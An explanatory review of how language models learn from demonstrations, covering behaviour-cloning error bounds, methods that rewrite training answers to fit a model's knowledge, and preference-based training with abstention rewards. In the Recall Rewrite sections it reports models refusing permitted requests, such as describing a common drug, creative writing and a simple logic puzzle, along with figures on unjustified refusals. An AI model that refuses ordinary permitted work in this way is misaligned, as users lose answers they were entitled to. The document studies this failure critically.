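The older theoretical objection to behaviour cloning is that mistakes can compound over long sequences. A model that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. For example, if a model trained to copy an expert driver drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no demonstrations of how to steer back.

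Ross and Bagnell quantified this worry with a bound in 2010, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates. Suppose a task has *H* steps, each worth up to one point, and the copier chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. The copier can then lose up to about ε*H*² points, because it has *H* chances to make its first mistake and can lose up to *H* points once it does.

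If a copier has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

How much this matters depends on whether the copier can recover from an error. If each error loses only the point for the step where it occurs, the expected loss is one point out of 100. If the first error also loses the points for every later step, the expected loss is about 37 points. Without recovery, a ten-step task with the same error rate would lose only about half a point, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about 70 times as large.

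DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, deals with this by having the expert label the states the learner reaches during training. The learner acts, the expert records what they would have done in each of those states, and the learner trains on the labels. The driver is therefore shown how to steer back from the edge. According to Foster and colleagues, DAgger's loss is proportional to μ*H*, where μ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When errors are easy to correct, μ stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to length.

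Using DAgger on a language model would require experts to continue the model's half-finished answers, which is much slower than collecting complete answers. It also would not solve the phone company's problem, because the agent's labels would still depend on the screen.

### A guarantee that does not depend on length

Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic growth is not inevitable. It comes from an analysis that counts wrong actions step by step, while SFT minimizes the log loss, the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, their guarantee for this loss is

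$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the difference between the average reward of the demonstrator π* and that of the trained copier. On the right, *n* is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner could represent, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The number of steps does not appear. The result rests on these assumptions:

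- The demonstrator's policy is one of the policies that the learner can represent. Foster and colleagues call this realizability.
- The demonstrations are independent, complete runs of the demonstrator's policy.
- Training finds the policy with the lowest log loss.
- The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.
- The total reward for a run lies between 0 and *R*.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The copier and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the demonstrator's run or the copier's. The copier's expected loss is at most *R* times this chance. Minimizing the log loss keeps this chance small because the log loss is computed from the probability of the whole run.

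Suppose the learner can represent a million policies, has 10,000 demonstrations and can earn at most one point per run. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.015 points, whether runs last 100 steps or 10,000. A 1% error rate per step would still spoil 63% of 100-step runs. Under these assumptions, therefore, training on longer runs must produce a lower error rate per step.

These numbers do not carry over to real language models, which have so many possible weight settings that the bound is useless as a numerical prediction. The bound is still informative about how the loss grows, but only if the model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. With separate weights for each step, ln |Π| would itself grow with length.

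Human writers also vary their answers, which violates the assumption of a fixed action. Foster and colleagues have a version of their result for such demonstrators, in which the loss can shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*. The loss still does not depend on the answer's length if the total reward is fixed, as when a judge gives one score to a whole answer. If each step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, and in the worst case even being able to consult an expert during training does not help. Both versions compare the model with its demonstrator, though models sometimes surpass unreliable demonstrators.

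The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. The demonstrators were neural networks, not people, and each student had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences.

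### When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator

The realizability assumption fails when the demonstrator uses information the model does not have. The phone company's agent chooses the fee by looking at the customer's plan, and a model that sees only the request cannot follow that rule, whatever its weights.

One could instead treat the transcripts as if they came from an imaginary agent who never looks at the screen and picks between the two fees at random, in the proportions they show. The model can represent this agent's policy, and the guarantee for demonstrators who vary their answers would then apply. But it would ensure only that the model does about as well as this agent, who is wrong 32% of the time.

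Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when the assumption fails, a condition they call misspecification. They mention hidden information in robotics as one cause and the training of a weak student on a powerful teacher's output as another. The small Llama that Zhang and colleagues trained on DeepSeek's solutions may be a case of the latter. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far a model is from its demonstrator by the squared Hellinger distance *D*², which compares their probabilities for whole responses and is zero when these are identical. They then look for the smallest factor *C* for which

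$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*) + \text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

If the factor *C* were 1, training would eventually find a model as close to the demonstrator as any the learner can represent. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that sums a separate loss for each token, *C* must grow at least in proportion to the response's length in the worst case.

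Training on demonstrations can favor a model that departs from the demonstrator more often. Suppose a demonstrator always gives the same 1,000-token answer to a given prompt, and training must select one of two models. Model A copies the demonstrator perfectly on 99.9% of prompts, but on the rest it gives each demonstrated token a probability of only 0.5. Model B gives each demonstrated token a probability of 0.9995 on every prompt. The average loss per answer is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for A and about 0.50 for B, so training favors B. Yet B departs from the demonstrator somewhere in 39% of its answers, compared with 0.1% for A. With 100-token answers, training would still favor B, but B would depart from the demonstrator in only 5% of them.

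Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator comparing whole responses can keep *C* constant regardless of response length, but it requires too much computation for large models. They also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on length for a simplified class of language models. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how much response length harms ordinary SFT.

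Demonstrations may not teach a model to answer correctly even when they are all correct. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) note that a mathematics problem can have millions of correct written solutions, and that predicting which one a particular student will write is harder than judging whether a solution is correct. They therefore assume that the standard of correctness is simple, but assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. Under this assumption, some natural forms of likelihood training can fail however many demonstrations there are.

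Suppose a demonstrator always gives the same correct answer to a question, and the learner considers two standards of correctness. The true standard accepts 101 answers. The false one accepts 100, of which only the demonstrated answer is correct. The learner must choose the standard that makes the demonstrations more probable, then answer at random from its list. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the false standard and 1/101 under the true one, so the learner chooses the false standard and is right 1% of the time. A real language model would not be so restricted and could repeat the demonstrated answer, so the example is more useful as a caution about theory than as a prediction about SFT.

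Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that gives each possible standard a weight, adds up the weights of the standards each answer meets, and chooses the answer with the highest total. After each demonstration, it discards the standards that the demonstrated answer fails. It then doubles the weight of those that the demonstrated answer meets but the learner's own answer fails. With a million possible standards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. This method would not help the phone company, because the request alone does not determine which fee is correct.

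### What separates the two bounds

The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026) still cites the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer inferring a reward over behaviour cloning. Earlier, it reports that exactly minimizing the SFT loss gives a guarantee that does not deteriorate over long tasks. It also observes that models trained with SFT alone usually do worse than those that also receive reward-based training.

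The two bounds are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The quadratic bound assumes only that the learner has a low error rate in the states the demonstrator visits, and it allows one mistake to ruin all the remaining steps. Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that training has minimized the log loss over complete runs and that the learner can represent the demonstrator. To avoid quadratic growth, it also limits the total reward or, if each step earns its own reward, assumes shared weights and a deterministic demonstrator.

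The quadratic bound is a weak general argument against SFT, because SFT uses the log loss and shared weights, and people often judge an answer as a whole. But Zeng and colleagues note that training a neural network does not minimize the loss exactly, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. Realizability is also doubtful when the writer used information that the model lacks. The phone company's model goes wrong at the first uncertain word, so it would fail even if its whole answer were a single number.

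## The case for rewriting demonstrations to fit the model

When a writer relies on information that the model lacks, developers can edit the demonstration before training. They try to keep what it teaches, such as how to answer a question clearly, and change any claims the model doesn't have the knowledge to make, such as a date it never learned.

Roboticists do something similar when they retarget a human movement to a robot's joints. Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024) write in *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* that when the bodies differ, researchers either simplify the model of the human body or search for a robot trajectory that roughly matches the person's. With text, developers can likewise simplify a demonstration by deleting facts that the model doesn't know, or produce an approximate match by having the model reach the same conclusion in its own words. Text is harder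 in one respect, because developers have to estimate what a language model knows, whereas a robot's joint limits are in its specifications.

### Fitting the facts

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write more accurate biographies. The pretrained model wrote two sets of training biographies, one from memory and one with the help of retrieved documents. On test biographies, retrieval raised the average share of supported claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. Yet fine-tuning on the retrieval-assisted set produced a less accurate model than fine-tuning on the set written from memory, with 35.7% of claims supported against 37.9%. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected from Schulman's argument, because the retrieved documents contained facts that the model did not have in its weights.

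FLAME therefore replaces some human answers with the model's own. Lin and colleagues started with 3,200 prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. A language model sorted the prompts into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. The researchers kept the human answers for the second group. For each prompt in the first group, the pretrained model wrote ten new answers, using five similar prompts and their human answers as examples. It wasn't given the human answer to the prompt itself, so it had to rely mainly on its own knowledge.

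However, a model's own answer may still be a guess. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared FLAME with three methods that examine individual claims:

- UNIT-cut, a method from 2025, splits the human answer into claims and removes those to which the model assigns a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the model's own answer, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia. A second model then writes an answer from the supported claims.
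- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and removes claims that the model cannot consistently recall when questioned.

Suppose someone asks about a bridge, and a human demonstrator writes, "It's a steel arch bridge that opened in 1931. It is 412 metres long, and the view at sunset is lovely." Recall Rewrite begins by having a helper model, in this case OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, split the answer into claims. The remark about the view is an opinion, so it stays. For each of the other three claims, the helper writes five differently worded questions that make sense on their own. The base model, which is the pretrained model before fine-tuning, answers every question twice. The helper then labels each answer as entailing the claim (E), contradicting it (C) or unrelated to it (U). The results might look like this:

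| Claim | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Questions with an E | Questions with a C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | E E | E E | E U | U U | E E | 4 | 0 | known |
| Opened in 1931 | E E | E C | E E | C C | E U | 4 | 2 | known |
| 412 metres long | C C | C C | U C | C E | C C | 1 | 5 | unknown |

A claim counts as known if the answers to at least two questions entail it and the answers to at most two contradict it. The first threshold guards against a question that gives the answer away, and the second allows for vague questions with several valid answers. In this example, the claim about the length fails the test, so the helper rewrites the demonstration as "It's a steel arch bridge that opened in 1931, and the view at sunset is lovely." If the prompt had asked only for the length, nothing useful would remain, and the helper would return the refusal "I cannot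 answer as I have insufficient information."

The procedure can delete correct facts because it tests what the model can recall, not what is true. In one real case, a human answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy combined. The helper removed the 85% figure and left the rest of the human answer unchanged.

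### What the model gains and loses

Becker and colleagues applied the four methods to 3,468 English prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, and fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on each version. They tested the models on 500 WildHalu prompts about real-world entities and on requests for biographies of 500 people. Other language models split the responses into claims and checked them against web pages or Wikipedia.

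| Training data | WildHalu: supported share | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported share | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
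| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but also the fewest supported claims and the most refusals. Judging from the table, it avoided about 1,300 false claims on WildHalu and lost about 1,900 true ones. On biographies, which include many obscure people, it avoided about 7,000 false claims and lost 2,500 true ones. The trade-off is therefore much better where most of the original model's claims are false. UNIT-cut avoided fewer false claims, about 600 on WildHalu and 2,900 on biographies, but lost almost no true ones. A developer who wants informative answers might reasonably prefer it.

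FLAME did not improve accuracy. Lin and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.6 points on biographies, but they used a larger model and also trained it on preference comparisons chosen by a fact-checking system, so the gain doesn't show that self-written demonstrations help on their own. In their first experiment, too, fine-tuning the model on its own biographies slightly lowered its accuracy, from 39.1% to 37.9%.

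Refusals explain much of Recall Rewrite's effect. FActScore, one of the scores that Becker and colleagues report, counts a refusal as a fully supported answer, and by that measure accuracy on biographies rose from 34.1% to 76.4%. The shares in the table exclude refusals. Most of the refusals were sensible, since fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true for 224 of the 252 people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe. The ordinary model had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who won a television contest. When both models answered, the Recall Rewrite model still averaged 8.0 false claims per biography, along with 10.3 true ones, compared with 15.6 false and 14.7 true for the ordinary model.

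The rewritten training set contained 302 refusals. When Becker and colleagues reduced these to 100, the model refused only 66 biographies, and its supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. On WildHalu, the supported share fell only from 84.2% to 82.8%. So much of the gain on biographies seems to come from the refusal examples, and less from removing single claims. However, a separate experiment that varied only the share of known claims also found an effect.

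The results were similar for OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters. Recall Rewrite raised its supported share from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies. General abilities changed little. The Qwen model's average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9.

Rewriting the whole dataset cost $43.98 in fees for the helper model, about 1.3 cents per demonstration. At that rate, a million demonstrations would cost nearly $13,000, plus the computing time for the base model's answers. This is cheap compared with human labour, but Becker and colleagues consider the procedure too expensive for large training sets. They also expect it to work less well on complex answers that combine many facts.

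Recall Rewrite would only partly solve the phone company's problem. The base model could not consistently recall a fee that depends on the customer's plan, so the rewritten transcripts would probably contain refusals instead of fees. A model trained on them would quote fewer wrong prices, but it would not learn to ask which plan the customer has, because the method never adds questions.

### Fitting the wording

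A demonstration may contain only familiar facts and still differ from anything the model would have written. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the model rewrite its own training data. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model receives the prompt together with the original answer, labelled as a reference, and writes a response of its own.
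2. A simple check compares the two. In mathematics, a script extracts the final answer from the rewrite, and if it differs from the original, the original demonstration stays in the dataset.
3. Ordinary SFT follows on the resulting mixture of rewrites and originals.

A model that prefers factoring could then train on a factored solution to a quadratic equation, even if the demonstration completed the square.

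Yang and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, long obsolete. Before training, it solved 29.4% of the problems in GSM8K, for which people had written the solutions. Training on the human solutions raised this to 31.9%, and training on the model's rewrites raised it to 34.4%. With a set of coding examples, training on the rewrites did slightly worse than training on the originals, at 18.3% against 18.9%. These differences are too small to show much about learning new tasks, and Yang and colleagues used rewriting mainly to reduce forgetting.

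Self-rewriting does not filter out unfamiliar facts. Because the reference answer is in the prompt, the model can copy "1931" into its rewrite whether or not it could have produced the year on its own. FLAME has the opposite weakness because it withholds the human answer, so the training data loses facts that the model could have produced but happened to leave out.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, identify another flaw in self-rewriting. The model writes the new answer with the reference in view, but then trains to produce it from the question alone. A sentence that is probable in the first situation may be improbable in the second. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate rewriter, made from the original model plus a small set of adjustable weights. Its reward for each rewrite is

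$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\big(1 + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{likelihood}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{diversity}}\big)$$

The first term, *r*<sub>task</sub>, is 1 if a script confirms the final answer and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the reasoning sound. Otherwise it is 0, and the rewrite gets no reward, however natural it sounds. The likelihood term is higher for rewrites to which the original model assigns a higher probability given only the question. The diversity term favours a rewrite that differs in meaning from other correct rewrites of the same solution, which makes the rewriter less likely to converge on one template. The constants λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> weight the last two terms. After training, the rewriter processes the dataset, and the original solution replaces any rewrite that fails the correctness check.

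The experiments used public collections of mathematics solutions that language models had largely written or reformatted, so they do not test human wording directly. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary SFT raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 18.9 to 21.8, self-rewriting raised it to 19.8, and the trained rewriter raised it to 21.1. On a Mistral model, the trained rewriter scored 16.5 and ordinary SFT scored 15.4. Simple self-rewriting therefore lost much of the benefit of the demonstrations, and the trained rewriter recovered most or all of it.

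A solution can also be too hard for a small model to follow. In *Beyond Templates*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) have the student model finish an expert's solution from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. If it succeeds six times in ten after the third step but only twice in ten after the fourth, they keep the expert's first three steps and have the student write the rest. They discard the example if the resulting final answer is wrong.

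Wu and colleagues applied this method to 5,383 solutions written by QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. Training a half-billion-parameter model on the unchanged solutions lowered its average accuracy on seven tests from 27.9% to 19.2%, while training it on the 1,829 solutions that remained after adaptation gave 28.1%. A three-billion-parameter model fell from 50.4% to 43.7% when trained on unchanged solutions and reached 51.5% when trained on adapted ones. Adaptation prevented the drop in average accuracy, but the gains over the original models were only 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points.

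### Learning from a version of the model that has seen the answer

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the demonstration without training on its words or on a rewritten copy. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it receives only the question and writes a response. As the teacher, it receives the question and the demonstration, then assigns probabilities to each next token along the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With *x* for the question, *c* for the demonstration and *y* for the student's response, the loss they use in practice is

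$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the response before token *t*. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

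Suppose the demonstration reads "It opened in 1931", and the student writes "The bridge opened in" and gives 1931 a probability of 0.01. The teacher has the demonstration in its prompt and might give 1931 a probability of 0.95, so training raises the student's probability. The earlier words need little adjustment, because the student generated them and the teacher probably gives them fairly high probability too. Ordinary SFT would also have trained the student to begin with "It".

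The method depends on a good teacher. On a set of tool-use tasks, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the right tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The demonstration contained the right call, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's responses and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than SFT did, with a divergence of 0.68 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) compared with 1.26.

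Self-distillation had its clearest advantage over SFT when demonstrations gave answers without reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on medical questions. SFT on such answers, taken from the training pipeline of another medical model, lowered its score to 23.5% and shortened its responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation from the same data raised the score to 43.7%, with responses of 4,180 tokens. The SFT model had learned from the short demonstrations to think less, whereas the teacher in self-distillation supplied the missing reasoning in a style the model already used.

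Self-distillation can also teach new facts, which is the opposite of what Recall Rewrite does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the Qwen model on questions and answers generated from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which it could not have known about. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of the test questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% against 80%. The training set was about five times as long as the articles, so it probably covered many facts repeatedly, whereas an Open Assistant answer may mention a fact only once. The results show that a model can learn unfamiliar facts from enough examples, but they don't show whether it also starts guessing about other subjects.

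The teacher still has information that the student lacks, so the original problem can return. Students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" because the teacher had a text, although they had none. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly removed this habit, but Shenfeld and colleagues call that a heuristic fix. The method would also do little for the phone company. A teacher shown "€5" in one transcript and "€2" in another will favour the demonstrated fee each time. With the loss above, the student will learn the average, which is close to the earlier 80% and 20%.

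*iSDFT* (2026) criticizes the method for treating the teacher as the complete solution, when the teacher's predictions might serve better as a direction for improvement. Training also took Shenfeld and colleagues about four times as long as SFT, because the student has to write a response at every step. With a three-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than SFT because the model could not make enough use of a demonstration in its prompt.

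Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, obtained much weaker results with the same method. They trained four models of three to eight billion parameters on tool use and three science subjects, and on average self-distillation did worse than SFT for every model. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama, it reached 41.4%, compared with 70.5% for SFT and 48.0% before training. It usually preserved earlier abilities better, however. They suggest that a student's early answers are often wrong and that the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide when the answer is wrong. Small size cannot fully explain the Llama result, since Shenfeld and colleagues had succeeded with a seven-billion-parameter model. The method may be sensitive to the model and settings, and Zhu and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own.

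Zhu and colleagues' alternative, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, keeps the demonstrated text and changes only the target at each token. SFT treats the demonstrated token as the only right choice, while their method trains the student to match the probabilities of a teacher that has seen the whole demonstration. If the demonstration begins with "It", the teacher may still give some probability to "The", so the student can keep that option. The method requires no new responses during training, and its average accuracy was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than SFT's on the four models.

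### Adding the reasoning that people leave out

For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people carrying out 22,625 tasks on their own computers, in order to train models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The recordings contained too much detail about what people did, sometimes thousands of mouse movements and key presses for a single task, and nothing about why they did it.

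The first step is much like retargeting. Simple rules merged the raw signals into actions available to the model, such as clicking at a position, scrolling or typing a string, which left an average of 18.6 steps per task. Each action also needed a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, the software used a frame from before the pointer started moving, because a frame from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the right button and reveal the answer.

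Models trained on these screenshots and actions alone did badly, completing 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write the missing reasoning in three roles:

- A reflector compares the screens before and after each step. It explains what changed, or why the step was mistaken or redundant, and training skips the bad steps.
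- A generator sees the task, the history and the action the person took, and writes the thoughts that could have led to it.
- A summarizer rewrites vague task descriptions and scores the quality of each recording.

In a comparison on the same kind of data, replacing a shorter style of written reasoning with this more reflective one raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%. The largest model eventually reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the test, the best result among open models at the time, but its training data also included 8,000 recordings of an AI agent at work.

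Claude's text is not a record of what the person thought. Someone may click on a menu because they have used the program for years, while Claude has to justify the click from the screen and the task history. That can be an advantage, because the model will have the same information when it acts. But when the screen and history don't explain the click, Claude may invent a reason, and the model then learns to invent reasons too. The comparison also cannot show how much of the gain came from making human behaviour easier to follow and how much from imitating Claude, a stronger model.

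### Errors that rewriting introduces

Becker and colleagues published examples of errors made by their own method, some of which came from how it questioned the model. One human answer said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but every question also asked for the city, and it named the wrong city for three questions, so the claim counted as unknown. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed for the Qwen model, 19% had received no contradicting answer. Those claims were removed because too few answers matched them, sometimes due to an overly strict comparison.

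The helper model made other mistakes in its rewrites. When told to remove one claim about the Rust programming language, it replaced working code with a different version. It also replaced the answer to a simple logic puzzle with a refusal, even though no claim in the human answer had failed the test. The puzzle was whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. Of the 302 refusals in the training data, 114 replaced answers in which at most a quarter of the factual claims were unknown. More than half of those 114 answers contained code.

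Models trained on such data can refuse too much. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, even though the ordinary model had made 21 claims about it, all correct. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for creative writing. On questions about invented concepts, it refused 66% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 44% for the ordinary model, but only 71% of its refusals were justified, compared with 79% of the ordinary model's. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when no claim has failed the test, but this would prevent only the most obvious unnecessary refusals.

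A high refusal rate is not unique to rewriting. Qwen's official chat model, which was trained for much longer, refused 85 WildHalu prompts and 243 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model or more. Yet it made 8,722 supported claims on WildHalu, compared with 6,157 for the Recall Rewrite model. So a model can refuse often and still be informative when it answers. The loss of true claims may be a more serious drawback of Recall Rewrite than the refusals, and a developer who removes facts from the demonstrations may have to supply them through retrieved documents or further pretraining.

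Rewriting is easiest to defend when a program can check the result, as in mathematics. For open-ended answers, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, warn that a model's rewrites can drift from the original meaning. They reject a rewrite if its embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, is too far from that of the original. This check can catch a rewrite that changes the subject, but it would probably miss one that changed 1931 to 1913. Another model then combines the accepted rewrites with the original answers, and several judge models score the results. Language models had extracted the original questions and answers from documents. People can also do the checking, as in iterative label refinement, where their comparisons help decide whether a model's answer should replace the human one.

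## The case for having people compare answers instead of writing them

Instead of correcting human-written answers, developers can ask people to judge the model's answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, a person picks the best one, and training makes answers like it more likely. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

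Comparing the model's own answers avoids part of the mismatch between demonstrator and learner, because none of the answers requires a skill or a way of writing that the model lacks. The judge can also penalize guesses. If the model invents a length for an obscure bridge in one answer and writes "I don't know" in another, the judge can prefer the second. A human demonstrator would probably have looked up the length and stated it.

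Goldberg adds a more theoretical reason. Demonstrations give only positive feedback, so a careless teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important cases. For example, if every demonstration answers its question, nothing in the data counts against the rule "always give an answer". A learner that tries this rule on new questions can discover the mistake if it gets truthful feedback that its answers are wrong.

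Schulman wanted to use both demonstrations and reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, he proposed demonstrations that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, to teach the model how to do these things. Imitation doesn't teach the model when to do them, but reinforcement learning can, because confident answers tend to score well on subjects the model knows and badly on others. The plan depends on the model having some sense of what it knows, and Schulman thought that models did, at least for simple questions. Goldberg points out that imitation has to come first, because a model can't be rewarded for writing "I don't know" if it never writes it.

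### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *c* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). This is better than 0 when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 3, the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. At 80% it would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, and at 70% it would lose 0.2. The threshold is 50% when *c* = 1 and 90% when *c* = 9. The phone company's model is right 80% of the time if it always quotes €5, so quoting €5 without asking scores better than saying nothing when *c* = 3 but worse when *c* = 9.

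If errors cost nothing, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks score models this way, with no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test instructions and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, which is the same rule. (They give a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula yields 3.)

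Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with *c* = 1 in *TruthRL*. The table shows their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that answered from memory, averaged over four sets of factual questions. They call the wrong answers hallucinations.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
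| SFT with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, "I don't know" scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, "I don't know" scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The third and fifth rows support Schulman's division of labour. Both models declined to answer nearly half of the questions, but the one trained by reinforcement learning was much better at choosing which ones to decline. The SFT model in the third row had received fairly good information about its own limits, because Wei and colleagues had sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the questions that got no correct answer.

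A larger Llama model, rather than people, judged the answers in this experiment by checking them against reference answers, so the results show what a well-informed judge could achieve. The trained model was also overconfident on the hardest set of questions, where only 34% of the answers it gave were right, well below the 50% threshold.

A suitable reward may not be enough to teach a model when to abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with rewards corresponding to thresholds between 60% and 90%, and found no consistent gains from the reinforcement learning variations they tried. They had more success with a separate selector trained to predict whether an answer was correct. On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers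 from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with filtering answers by the original model's calibrated confidence. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it scored worse than never answering. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, so a longer run might have done better.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A comparison doesn't give either answer a score, so RLHF has to infer scores from many comparisons. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and that judges perceive the scores with some random error. The probability that a judge prefers answer *y*<sub>w</sub> to answer *y*<sub>l</sub> is then

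$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a number. Developers train it to minimize the average of −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)) over the comparisons, where the judge preferred *y*<sub>w</sub> to *y*<sub>l</sub>.

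The reward model then supplies the scores for reinforcement learning on new prompts. Zeng and colleagues write the goal as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, usually the model after SFT, and β sets the size of the KL penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers and may give high scores to strange ones. If the model could adopt any probabilities at all, the best ones would be

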